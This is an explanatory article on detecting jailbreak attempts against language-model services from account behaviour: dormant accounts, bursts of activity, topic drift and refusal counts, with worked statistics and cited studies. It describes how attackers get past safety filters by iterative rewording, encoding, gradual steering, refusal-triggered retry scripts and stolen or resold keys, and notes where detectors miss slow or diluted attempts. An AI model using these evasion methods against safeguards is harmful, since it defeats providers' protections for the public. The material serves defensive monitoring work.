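# Detecting jailbreak attempts from account behaviour: dormant accounts, bursts of activity and changes of subject

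## What account behaviour can reveal about a jailbreak attempt

Developers train large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, like those for working malware or a nerve agent recipe, and usually add automatic filters as a second barrier. A jailbreak attempt is a user's effort to get help from a model that this training or these filters should withhold. The user might wrap the request in a story, encode it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or work up to it over a long conversation. Failed attempts count too, and may matter more for detection than successful ones, because someone who meets a refusal often tries again and every try leaves a record.

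A provider can look for jailbreak attempts in the text of each prompt and response. It can also look at when somebody last used the account, how many prompts the account normally sends, and what its owner tends to ask about. An account-level signal is a measurement of this behaviour over time.

### What filters catch

A prompt-level filter classifies a single prompt, response or exchange without using the account's history. Typically, one filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model and another checks the response before it reaches the user.

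Much of the research on jailbreaks attacked models without their safety filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published attacks against seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful prompts. It counted an attack as successful only if it passed the filter on both input and output and still produced harmful text. At least one filter caught nearly every attack, but this result is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every benign prompt in the comparison. The results for o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers used as a filter, are better evidence. It never let through more than 9% of any attack's prompts, though it flagged 14% of benign prompts and cost about a cent per sample. The benign prompts were chosen to be difficult, such as a request for a history of bomb technology,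 so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. LlamaGuard, a model built for filtering, flagged 96% of plain harmful requests and only 6% of benign ones, but it let through nearly half of the prompts from one attack when GPT-4o was the target.

An earlier benchmark, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), found worse results. The detection rate of some specialised filters sometimes fell close to zero, either when the user asked a harmful question outright or when they encoded it in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. As in the other evaluation, asking a general-purpose LLM whether the question was harmful worked much better.

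The most interesting result in Xin and colleagues for account-level detection comes from a small side experiment. They tested TAP, an automated attack in which one LLM keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. It succeeded 97.6% of the time against an unfiltered model, but only 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation filter in place. They then changed the attack so that it kept going until the output also got past the filter. Success rose to 88.3%, and the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that filters make jailbreaking take more effort. They do, but one or two more rounds is not much extra effort. The experiment also covered only one attack on one small model (Mistral-7B), so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial service. But an attacker who adapts to a commercial service's filter probably also has to keep trying,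 and a provider that keeps a record of earlier prompts can notice the repeated attempts.

### What filters miss

A filter of this kind doesn't take earlier attempts into account, so the fourteenth rewording of a refused request will pass if it looks innocuous enough. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email "for security testing", is refused several times, and then gradually steers the assistant towards the same thing. The paper recommends watching for near-duplicates of refused prompts and for rapid shifts in a session's apparent aim. It doesn't report measured detection rates for this proposal, but the reasoning seems sound.

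The filter also has no information about who normally uses the account. A question about toxic chemicals gets the same score whether it comes from an account used for years to discuss chemistry or one used until yesterday to write birthday poems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says of violence that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations is more worrying. The company's automated systems analyse both content and behaviour, and trained staff review what the systems flag. Stateful detection means keeping information from earlier prompts or sessions and judging them together.

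### Three signals and an example

Suppose an account's owner uses it through the winter for cover letters and holiday plans, and then nobody uses it for four months. One evening somebody sends 60 prompts from it, all about pesticides and their effect on the nervous system, a subject that nobody has raised on the account before.

The four months of silence are dormancy (or staleness), a long period without use before an account becomes active again. Dormancy is different from age, since someone may use a five-year-old account every day. The 60 prompts are a burst, a rise in prompts, refusals or flagged prompts well above the baseline within a short period. The baseline is the record of past behaviour, of this account or similar ones, with which the provider compares new behaviour. The move to pesticides is topic drift, a shift away from the account's earlier subjects.

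Each of these facts could have an innocent or a malicious explanation. The owner may have spent the four months using a competing chatbot, or had nothing to ask. But a thief with a list of stolen passwords would also do well to pick an account that nobody has opened since spring, because the owner is less likely to notice. A student with an exam in the morning could easily send 60 prompts, and so could someone rewording one refused request until it works. Reading the prompts helps to distinguish these two cases, because 60 different questions look quite unlike 60 versions of the same one. The new subject may come from a job at a garden centre or a poisoned dog, but it may also mean that someone else is using the account, or that the owner has started the misuse they opened it for.

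An agronomy student who doesn't use the service all summer and comes back in the first week of term will show a dormant period, a burst of activity and a change of subject. Because one innocent event can produce all three signals, a provider cannot count them as independent pieces of evidence.

Researchers have published measured results on changes of subject and on misuse spread over many sessions, but most public evidence on dormancy concerns stolen accounts on other kinds of service. The value of dormancy for detecting jailbreaks is inferred from that evidence.

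### What a provider has on record

A provider can hold data on an account's sign-up date, last use, prompts per hour, refusals, filter hits and subjects, and on the device and network behind each session. It logs some of this directly and has to compute the rest, for example by counting timestamps or running a classifier over old conversations. The amount of data it has depends heavily on how the person reaches the model.

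People who log in to a consumer chat service leave the most complete record. In a privacy policy from April 2026, OpenAI (2026) lists the data it collects, including the IP address, the date and time of each request, the features and content a person uses, the time zone and country, the browser, and device identifiers. For such an account, the provider would have all three facts in the pesticide example. It could also check whether the evening's prompts came from the owner's usual laptop, which might settle the matter.

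An API customer is a business or developer whose own software sends prompts to the model through a programming interface. The account belongs to an organisation, and the network address is often a server's, so it gives little information about any person. OpenAI lets customers track usage by API key (the secret string that authorises requests), and recommends checking for unexpected usage if a key may have leaked. OpenAI's separate audit logs contain changes to users, projects, keys and settings, but no prompts. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs, together with the output of classifiers, for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal duties and some other needs.

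If the account in the running example were an API account, a thirty-day retention limit could leave the provider with a record of the four idle months but not of the conversations before them. Unless the provider had kept a summary of what those conversations were about, it could measure the dormancy and the burst of activity but not the change of subject.

The people who use a customer's app leave the model's provider the least account behaviour to examine. A language-learning app may have a million users, but the provider sees one organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process that counts repeated high-risk requests per organisation. To distinguish between users, it offers a `safety_identifier`, a stable code that the app attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks apps to scramble the username or email address into a code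 first, so that the provider can tell users apart without learning who they are. Anthropic and Meta can also receive such identifiers, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), the documentation of Vercel, a company that passes requests on to several providers.

The identifier is optional, which limits its usefulness. Apps have a reason to send it, because without one the whole organisation can lose access over a single user's misuse, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. But for visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session code instead. If the app issues a new code at each visit, returning visitors look new and dormancy can't be detected.

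### Where the idea comes from

The idea of comparing users with their own past behaviour is much older than chatbots. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection for computer systems. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new entry in the activity log with the right profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports anomalies. The hope is that an intruder who has the right password will still type unusual commands or be active at unusual hours. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory applied anomaly detection to computer sessions there, and in *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity* Vaccaro identified three possible causes of an anomaly, namely an intruder, a serious human error, or malicious behaviour by a legitimate user. The same list largely applies to anomalies in chat sessions.

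Banks and social networks adopted the same reasoning to detect fraud. A bank may call a cardholder whose card has been used for groceries in one town for years and is then used for electronics on another continent. A social network may lock an account that suddenly sends the same link to all its contacts. Both industries have victims who complain, which LLM providers mostly lack. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the bank learns whether its alarm was right. When account owners attempt jailbreaks themselves, nobody reports it, so the provider has to judge from the conversation whether the alarm was right.

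### What a flag can mean

If the provider flags the pesticide account, it may have found a jailbreak attempt. It may instead have found an account takeover, in which someone is using a stolen or bought account or access key, or a breach of terms, such as an owner renting out the login to strangers.

OpenAI's guidance on warnings and closures treats these matters separately. Attempts to bypass safeguards can bring a warning. Signs that someone else got into the account lead to a security restriction, which the company distinguishes from a safety suspension. Sharing accounts or keys against the terms can lead to closure. An account is for the individual who created it, and OpenAI tells anyone else to open their own. Providers also have rules unrelated to theft or jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic can lock accounts created in regions it does not support, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude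 có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese press article on why AI accounts get locked.

These cases look alike from outside. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions as grounds for an alert. It adds that sharing an account may set one off, and that an alert does not necessarily indicate wrongdoing. A resold login with twelve users will show bursts and abrupt changes of subject even if none of the twelve has ever attempted a jailbreak. A thief may only want free access to an expensive model. And a jailbreak attempt by the rightful owner, from the usual place and device, need not trigger any of the login checks. Account-level signals are therefore best at detecting a change in how an account is used. Deciding whether that change is a jailbreak attempt normally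 requires reading the prompts.

### How to count the errors

Five numbers describe how well a detector does. The counts below are invented, for a provider that checks 10,000 accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent use | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attempts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attempts, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but most of the cases this detector flags are innocent even though it flags only 2% of innocent cases.

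The base rate is the share of all accounts making real attempts, here 1%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears in real attempts than in innocent use, here 80% divided by 2%, or 40.

Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from a laboratory test can mislead. Xin and colleagues report a precision of 94% for LlamaGuard in a test where half the prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 14%. The likelihood ratio would be 16 in both settings.

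## Accounts that wake after long disuse

Suppose the owner of the account in the pesticide example opened it three years ago. Its four months of silence have left the provider with a stale baseline, which is a profile too old to predict what the owner will ask. If the owner spent the winter asking for help with cover letters, that history would predict the following week's requests fairly well, but would poorly predict what they ask after four months in a new job.

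Age, dormancy and a stale baseline need separate treatment because they can have opposite effects on how suspicious an account looks. Being three years old normally makes an account look more trustworthy, but four months of silence makes it look less so. The stale baseline makes almost anything the owner does next look odd.

One of Microsoft's checks on sign-ins to workplace accounts compares each sign-in with the user's earlier locations, devices and networks. Microsoft turns this check off for new users for at least five days while its algorithms learn their habits. A user can go back into this "learning mode" after a long period of inactivity, when the old baseline may be stale. This presumably prevents a lot of false alarms, but the check may also be off when a thief signs in to an account that nobody has used for months.

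### Why a silent account might matter

Someone who plans to break a provider's rules has a reason to use an account they don't mind losing. They might steal one, buy one, or register many at once and hold them for later. Each could produce a long gap in activity. A thief is better off picking a neglected account, and an account for sale may sit unused until the seller finds a buyer. Accounts registered in bulk may go unused from the day of sign-up, so they have a gap but almost no history before it.

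Using dormancy to detect jailbreak attempts therefore depends on dormancy being a sign that the account has changed hands, and on a change of hands making a jailbreak attempt more likely. Either assumption could be wrong, since most people who return to an old account are its owners and a buyer may only want cheap access.

### How to measure a gap

The raw measurement is the time between the last session and the new one. The provider can compare this gap with the account's own earlier gaps or with those of all accounts, and the two comparisons may give different results. A sixty-day gap is exceptional for someone who has never stayed away for more than a week, but such gaps occur constantly on a service with millions of casual users.

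The simplest model for the gaps between a user's visits is the exponential distribution, which assumes that the chance of a return in the next hour is the same however long the user has been away. If a user returns every two days on average, the probability of a gap longer than *t* days is e^(−t/2). For 60 days this is e^−30, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A service with a million such users would record about 180 million gaps a year, so the model predicts a gap that long roughly once every 60,000 years, whereas a real service of that size would probably see one within hours.

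The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a wrong assumption. People go on holiday, finish projects and lose interest, and someone who has been away for three weeks is less likely to return tomorrow than someone who was here yesterday. Real gaps therefore have a long tail, with very long ones much more common than you would expect from the average.

A small change to the model shows this. Suppose one gap in 200 is a real break, and that these breaks average 60 days while the other gaps average 1.7 days (the numbers are invented). The average over all gaps is still about two days.

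| Gap longer than | Exponential model | Model with occasional breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 in 150 | 1 in 140 |
| 30 days | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 330 |
| 60 days | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 540 |

The models almost agree at ten days but differ by a factor of about 20 billion at 60 days. A provider could find that the exponential model fits a few weeks of data well and still be badly wrong about long absences. In the model with occasional breaks, this user is away for 60 days or more about once every three years, so a million such users would produce over 900 of these returns a day.

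### Where to set the threshold

A provider should base its dormancy threshold on recorded gaps between sessions, not extrapolate it from an average. If it wants dormancy to flag no more than 1% of innocent sessions, it can sort a year of gaps by length and take the value that only 1% exceed. A single account rarely has enough history for this, since 40 gaps are too few to estimate the length of a one-in-500 gap. The provider has to use data from similar accounts, such as those of other people who return every couple of days, and can use the account's own longest gap as a rough check.

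Security teams often use a fixed period instead. According to Help Net Security's *Gateways to havoc*, a dormant service account (an account used by software, not a person) has no universally accepted definition, but 90 days of inactivity is typical. Google Cloud uses 180 days. A fixed period is easy to explain, but a 180-day limit would flag a gap of 181 days and not one of 179. A score that rises gradually with the length of the gap would avoid this.

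The strength of a long gap as evidence depends on how often it precedes jailbreak attempts, as well as how rare it is in innocent use. If 3% of jailbreak attempts and 1% of innocent sessions come after 60 days of silence, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is modest evidence. If the figure is 1% for both, the gap is worthless as a signal, however rare it is. Nobody seems to have published the figure for jailbreak attempts, so any claim about the strength of this signal is partly a guess.

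### What companies say about dormancy

No model provider appears to have publicly named dormancy as a sign of a jailbreak attempt, though this is hard to confirm. Some may well use it without saying so, because providers have good reasons not to publish their detection rules.

The nearest thing to a jailbreak alert for dormant accounts is an alert for intrusions into a customer's cloud systems, which need not involve a jailbreak. Google Cloud sells a monitoring service whose list of AI threats includes "Dormant Service Account Activity in AI Service". Google Cloud's *Initial Access* explains the general version of the alert, which covers any action by a service account after more than 180 days of inactivity. The example alert has a severity of "high", but the document advises the customer's security team to ask the account's owner whether they took the action, and to consider carefully how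 to respond, because deleting the account would cut off every application that relies on it.

Some security companies are more confident. Abnormal AI's *The Account That Woke Up* (2026) calls the reactivation of a dormant account one of the "highest-signal events in identity security", on the grounds that the legitimate owner isn't there to cause it. This is marketing and comes with no data. The reasoning is quite good for accounts that belonged to former contractors or retired software, because nobody with a right to them is likely to return. It doesn't apply to customers of a chat service, who are free to stop using it and come back later.

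If this is right, dormancy should be more informative for forgotten API keys than for personal accounts, because a key can keep working after the project it was made for has ended, and sometimes after the employee it was made for has left.

### Hijacked workplace accounts

Better data exist on how thieves behave inside a stolen account, though the data come from office software. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) started with 989 hijacked Microsoft Office 365 accounts at 120 organisations. The security company Barracuda Networks had flagged each account, and the organisations' staff had confirmed the thefts.

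The researchers first separated the attacker's logins from the owner's. For each account, they listed the countries, states or provinces, and devices in a month of logins ending a month before the first alarm. They attributed a later login to the attacker if it came from a new country, or if both the state or province and the device were new. When they checked 20 accounts by hand, this rule had a precision of 94% and a false-positive rate of 11%. It missed some attackers who logged in from the owner's region. Six organisations accounted for 68% of the accounts the rule flagged, so the researchers cut the sample to 159 accounts at 111 organisations.

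Attackers were active for at least a day in 51% of these accounts and for at least a week in 37%. In 74 accounts (47%), the longest pause between two attacker logins was a day or more. Shah and colleagues compared the attacker's locations before and after the pause, dividing the number that appeared in both periods by the number that appeared in either, and did the same for internet providers. In 50 accounts (31% of the sample), both results were 0.3 or less. They think that one group may have broken into these accounts and sold them to another. In 30 of the 50, attackers used Office applications at a higher rate after the pause, which would fit a buyer trying to get value from the purchase. But nobody observed a sale, and one attacker who changed networks would look similar.

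This gives some support to the idea that stolen accounts sit idle while they change hands. However, the study measured pauses between the attacker's logins, not how long the owner had been inactive. Somebody changed the password during the attack in only 2 of the 159 cases, so the owner may have been using the account all along. If so, a provider that measures time since last use would see no gap.

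The method is also badly suited to dormant accounts, because its rule needs a month of earlier logins for comparison. The researchers couldn't apply it to 276 of the original accounts, which had no such logins because their employers had become Barracuda customers too late. An account that its owner had abandoned would also have been excluded for lack of earlier logins.

### Account age and social bots

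People sometimes mistake evidence about account age for evidence about dormancy. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained classifiers to distinguish bots from people among 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,045 of which were bots. Account age was the most important feature in the classifier that used all the features, with an importance score of 0.141 out of a total of 1 across all features. The bot accounts were 1,429 days old on average, and the human accounts were 2,420 days old.

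In this study, account history distinguished bots from humans much better than text did. Katyal measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random bot above a random human, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Account features alone reached 0.977, against 0.830 for text features, and rewriting the text to look more human did not affect the account features. Account age was useful but not essential, since removing the features based on it in a separate test lowered the AUC only from 0.981 to 0.971.

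None of these features measured how long an account had been silent, and the data are from 2017 and 2018. In the study, young accounts were more likely to be bots. An account opened in 2019 and then forgotten would therefore look less suspicious on age, though it might be the kind a dormancy check is meant to catch. Katyal accepts that an attacker can get around the age feature by buying old accounts on the grey market. Katyal suggests looking instead for a break in behaviour, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. This is much closer to what dormancy and topic drift are meant to measure, but Katyal didn't test it.

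### Stolen access to language models

Thieves use other people's credentials to run language models, a practice that the security company Sysdig named "LLMjacking" in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed involved role play, most of it sexual.

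Some of this was clearly jailbreaking. Someone presented one prompt as part of an authorised test to get unrestricted content, and one attacker had a script that looked for typical refusal phrases and started again whenever it found one. But another user was apparently a student in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services, who wanted help with a university project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Sysdig doesn't report how long the credentials had been idle before the theft.

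A lawsuit provides the clearest link between theft and jailbreaking. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services. The group then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful material such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft says this took deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards. These are one party's allegations, though they are detailed and name four people.

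ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports, citing the complaint, that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that customers' keys were being used to produce illicit content, then investigated and established that the keys had been stolen. The content apparently alerted Microsoft to the theft, and neither account of the case mentions dormancy.

Still, old keys are a weakness. Graeber points out in *Artificial authentication* that keys for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, don't expire unless someone regenerates them, and that a request made with a key carries no user identity. A key from an abandoned project could therefore still work years later. The logs would show that the key was in use again, but not who was using it.

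More recent attacks depend less on dormant accounts. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots, which are decoy systems that researchers set up to attract attackers. The attackers didn't need old accounts because they looked for AI systems left open on the internet, then resold the access commercially.

### The resale market in 2026

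By the middle of 2026 there was a large grey market in access to models. Okta, a company that sells login and sign-up controls, found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. One of them, Poison Claude, said it bought accounts with free promotional credit and pooled them. Each customer gets a key and sends prompts to Poison Claude, which passes each prompt to an account in the pool. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active.

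Okta also found more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses, probably belonging to bots, in the logs of an AI video company that offers free trials. Bulk registration therefore does happen, and Okta lists "aging accounts to appear legitimate" among the reasons attackers create fake accounts. The published evidence on accounts held in reserve for later use goes no further than this. Okta doesn't say how many such accounts there are or how long they stay unused, and it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

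A dormancy check would probably miss much of this market. A seller with 872 active customers has no reason to leave a paid-for account idle for months, and gets the most from promotional credit by spending it. The check seems more likely to catch accounts that a seller registered in bulk and hasn't used yet. The second step of the argument also looks weak here, because Okta's list of what attracts buyers is mostly about price, privacy and access from countries such as China where the models aren't available. A buyer who wants cheap coding help has broken the provider's terms but doesn't need a jailbreak.

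### Ordinary reasons for coming back

Most returns have ordinary explanations, and the provider can check some of them without reading any prompts. A tax adviser who uses the model every spring will have a nine-month gap each year, and last year's gap should be visible in the timestamps. A new model brings back people who had given up on the old one. Thousands of dormant accounts may wake on release day, so it makes sense to compare each of them with that day's other returns rather than with those of a normal week. Someone who renews a lapsed subscription will often pay with the same card as before. A developer who picks up an old project may use the same API key, server and software as before.

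These checks can reassure a provider, but a failed check proves little. A person who returns after a year with a new laptop, bank card and job will fail most of the checks and, from the account records alone, will look much like a thief.

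## Sudden bursts of activity

Nobody knows in advance which wording will get past a model's training and filters, so searching for a jailbreak tends to produce failed attempts. There may be only a few, since the automated attack in Xin and colleagues' experiment needed just 3.4 rounds on average to get past a filter. If an account sends 20 prompts a day and normally gets one refusal a month, a few failed attempts will stand out in its refusal count but not in its daily total of prompts.

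### What to count

A burst can be a rise in the total number of prompts, in refused prompts, in prompts that a filter flags, or in near-identical retries, which repeat an earlier prompt with little or no change. One of these counts can rise sharply while the others don't. The numbers below are invented, and each row is one evening on one account.

| | All prompts | Refused | Flagged by a filter | Near-identical retries |
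|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student revising for an exam on pesticides | 60 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone rewording one refused request | 60 | 52 | 40 | 55 |
| Coding agent working through seven tasks | 60 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Program resending a request that times out | 60 | 0 | 0 | 59 |

The total is 60 in every row, so it only measures heavy use. Heavy use matters to a provider short of computing power, but detecting jailbreaks requires the other columns.

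Refusals are much better evidence, because a person who keeps rewording a forbidden request gets many of them quickly and most people don't. They are hard to count, since a model may answer only half of a request or avoid it without openly refusing, and the provider needs a classifier to decide whether that was a refusal. The count also stops rising once a jailbreak works, which is when the provider most wants an alert. Filters on the model's responses can partly fill this gap, because they may flag text that the model should have refused to write. But filters make mistakes, and these accumulate on busy accounts.

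Near-identical retries are strong evidence when they follow a refusal and weak evidence otherwise. A program that resends a request after a dropped connection sends exact copies, whereas somebody trying to find a jailbreak changes the wording. Agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and act on the results, are harder to handle. *SMetric* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, explains that each request in an agent's session resends the whole history so far. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, found that the median request on a large agent platform had 98.1% of its input already in a cache of recently processed text. A detector that compared whole requests would mistake almost every step of an agent's work for a retry, so it should compare only the newest message from the user. Agents also repeat tool calls. *From LLM Inference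 to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found so many repeated across sessions in deployed applications that it recommends storing the results for reuse.

By this reasoning, the most useful thing to count is a run of refusals to rewordings of the same request, and the total is nearly useless on its own. This conclusion rests on reasoning alone, because no provider seems to have published how much any of these counts rises during real jailbreak attempts.

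### Fixed limits

The simplest detector is a fixed rate limit. The provider counts each account's prompts and blocks or flags the account if it sends more than, say, 100 in an hour. If the count resets on the hour, someone can send 100 prompts at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, so a rolling window is safer.

A fixed limit needs no baseline and works on an account's first day. But the same limit applies to everyone, and 60 prompts in an evening will never reach it, however unusual they are for that account. People can also split their traffic across several accounts. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) noticed many users of one popular model becoming active at the same time, and suggest that some may have been multiple accounts splitting traffic to stay within platform limits.

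Elastic, whose software searches and monitors logs, published a rule for detecting unusual request volume on Azure OpenAI in *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the last 60 minutes of logs and groups chat requests by minute and by Azure resource, which is one customer's installation of the service. It raises an alert for any minute in which a resource receives at least ten requests and their average recorded length is 5,000 or more.

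The rule is meant to detect overload attacks, which flood the service to slow it down or knock it out. It would be bad at finding jailbreaks, because someone typing 60 short prompts in an evening would normally stay below both thresholds. Even for overload, Elastic warns that innocent activity can trigger the rule, such as scheduled batch processing, applications with large inputs, load tests and scripts that call the service frequently for business reasons. A later Elastic listing also includes unexpected system errors. Elastic suggests exempting known sources by resource name, account or time of day. This reduces false alarms, but the rule would also miss a thief using a stolen key for an exempt resource.

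Another rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, counts how often a user triggers the safety filters on Amazon's Bedrock service, which is much closer to counting jailbreak attempts. It runs on the same ten-minute schedule and looks for repeated violations because the user may be trying to get around the controls on purpose. Its query counts violations for each combination of user, model and cloud account, and raises an alert when any combination has more than one.

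Two violations is a very low threshold. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts, and its mistakes are independent. Someone who sends 20 innocent prompts within the hour has a 1.7% chance of getting two or more flags, and someone who sends 60 has a 12% chance. Heavy use therefore still raises the count, which was meant to be unaffected by it. A provider can correct for this by comparing the number of flags with the number expected from that many innocent prompts. Using the percentage of prompts flagged is simpler, but an attacker could lower it by adding harmless questions.

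### Deviation from the account's own average

A deviation score compares an account's activity with its own past. The provider counts the account's prompts per day over, say, the last 30 days and calculates the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day lies from the mean. It then subtracts the mean from today's count and divides the result by the standard deviation.

This calculation doesn't work for the pesticide account. The account sent nothing in the last 30 days, so the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the provider would have to divide by zero. The provider has to use activity from the winter as the baseline instead. Suppose the owner averaged 20 prompts a day then, and 60 arrive on the evening in question.

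If the provider has little history, it may take the standard deviation from a statistical model instead. The usual first choice is the Poisson model, which assumes that prompts arrive independently at a constant rate, as the exponential model for gaps does. In the Poisson model, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean, so a mean of 20 prompts gives a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. Sixty prompts are then (60 − 20) / 4.5, or 8.9 standard deviations above the mean.

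But people don't use a chatbot at a constant rate. Someone might send 50 prompts the day before a deadline and two on Sunday. The negative binomial model lets the rate vary from day to day. Its variance is *m* + *m*²/*r*, where *m* is the mean and *r* is a dispersion parameter. A smaller *r* means usage varies more from day to day. With a mean of 20 and *r* = 2, the variance is 20 + 400/2 = 220 and the standard deviation is 14.8. The same 60 prompts are now only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

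| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 20 | 220 |
| Score for 60 prompts | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Chance of 60 or more in a day | 1 in 2.4 trillion | 1 in 47 |
| Chance of 34 or more in a day | 1 in 370 | 1 in 6 |

The last row shows the source of the false alarms. A provider that assumes the Poisson model and flags any daily count more than three standard deviations above the mean will flag days with 34 prompts or more. With a million such accounts, it expects about 2,700 false alarms a day, but it will get about 160,000 if the negative binomial model is right.

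Using the correct standard deviation helps, but many false alarms remain. Three standard deviations above the mean is now 64.5 prompts, so the evening of 60 is not flagged, but about 1.4% of ordinary days still exceed the threshold, which produces 14,000 false alarms a day. As with gaps between visits, a threshold based on recorded counts is safer than one derived from a model.

According to published studies, LLM traffic is often too uneven for the Poisson model. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes sudden spikes and lulls that come from the way people use chatbots. *ServeGen* (2025), which analysed billions of requests on Alibaba Cloud, found that the Poisson model often fitted poorly, though it could fit one of the workloads well. Requests to a role-playing model showed no bursts for a whole day, probably because people typed them. The bursts in general-purpose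 traffic probably came partly from programs that submit requests in batches.

These studies mostly describe the combined traffic of many users, so a provider can't use them to choose a statistical model for one person's daily count. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, use a negative binomial distribution, but for requests arriving within the same millisecond, and only for small models. The dispersion of 2 in the example is invented. The most relevant finding is probably from *ServeGen*, which looked at the largest clients individually. They were fairly stable in most respects, such as the length of their requests, but not in their request rate, which is what a burst detector measures.

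### Adding up small excesses

A deviation score looks at one day at a time, so it can miss a modest rise that lasts a week. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control, and StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* describes its purpose as detecting small, persistent changes. The formula is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

where x_t is the count on day *t* and S_t is the running total. Each day the provider adds the new count and subtracts an allowance, *k*. Quiet days shrink the total, but it can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't earn the user credit for a later burst. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold, *h*.

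The table shows an invented week for an account that normally gets no more than one refusal a day, with *h* = 5 and two values of *k*.

| Day | Refusals | S_t with k = 2 | S_t with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 (alarm) | 1 |

A fixed limit of five refusals a day would never have raised an alarm. With *k* = 2, the sum raises one on the seventh day. Setting *k* = 3 cancels out almost all the refusals, so the sum never gets close to the alarm threshold.

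The allowance *k* sets how large a daily excess has to be before it counts, and *h* sets how much excess has to build up before the alarm goes off. Lowering *h* to 2 would bring the alarm forward to day 4, but a novelist who gets five refusals in one afternoon would also set it off. Raising either number reduces false alarms but delays or prevents real ones.

Quality engineers usually express both in standard deviations, as JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* does. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, *k* is typically 0.5 and *h* is 4 or 5, though it cites advice to use a larger *k*, such as 0.9, to avoid false alarms. Because *k* and *h* depend on the standard deviation, using the Poisson model to calculate it causes the same problem here. If *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5, a single day of 60 prompts raises the alarm for the account that averages 20 a day, whereas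 with the negative binomial standard deviation it takes three such days in a row.

A provider can also choose *k* and *h* according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases* (Bourke, 2021) gives tables for doing this from the average time between false alarms and the size of the increase to detect. One false alarm per account per year would mean about 2,700 a day across a million accounts. The tables assume a Poisson process, so uneven traffic would probably cause more false alarms than planned.

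Someone who tries one new wording a day will stay below any sensible *k*, so slow attempts escape rate detectors altogether.

### How agents and batch jobs changed normal volume

Until recently, a provider could reasonably assume that a person had typed each prompt. That assumption no longer holds because agents also send prompts. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) calls a workload agentic when one user request can start a long loop of model and tool calls with no human input in between.

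Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded their own daily use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. Each request from the 43 developers led to 8.8 model calls on average, so seven requests are typically enough to produce 60 calls. One session in a hundred had more than about 1,100 steps that the agent took without a new message from the user. The developers are researchers who build software for running LLMs, so they may well be heavier users than most.

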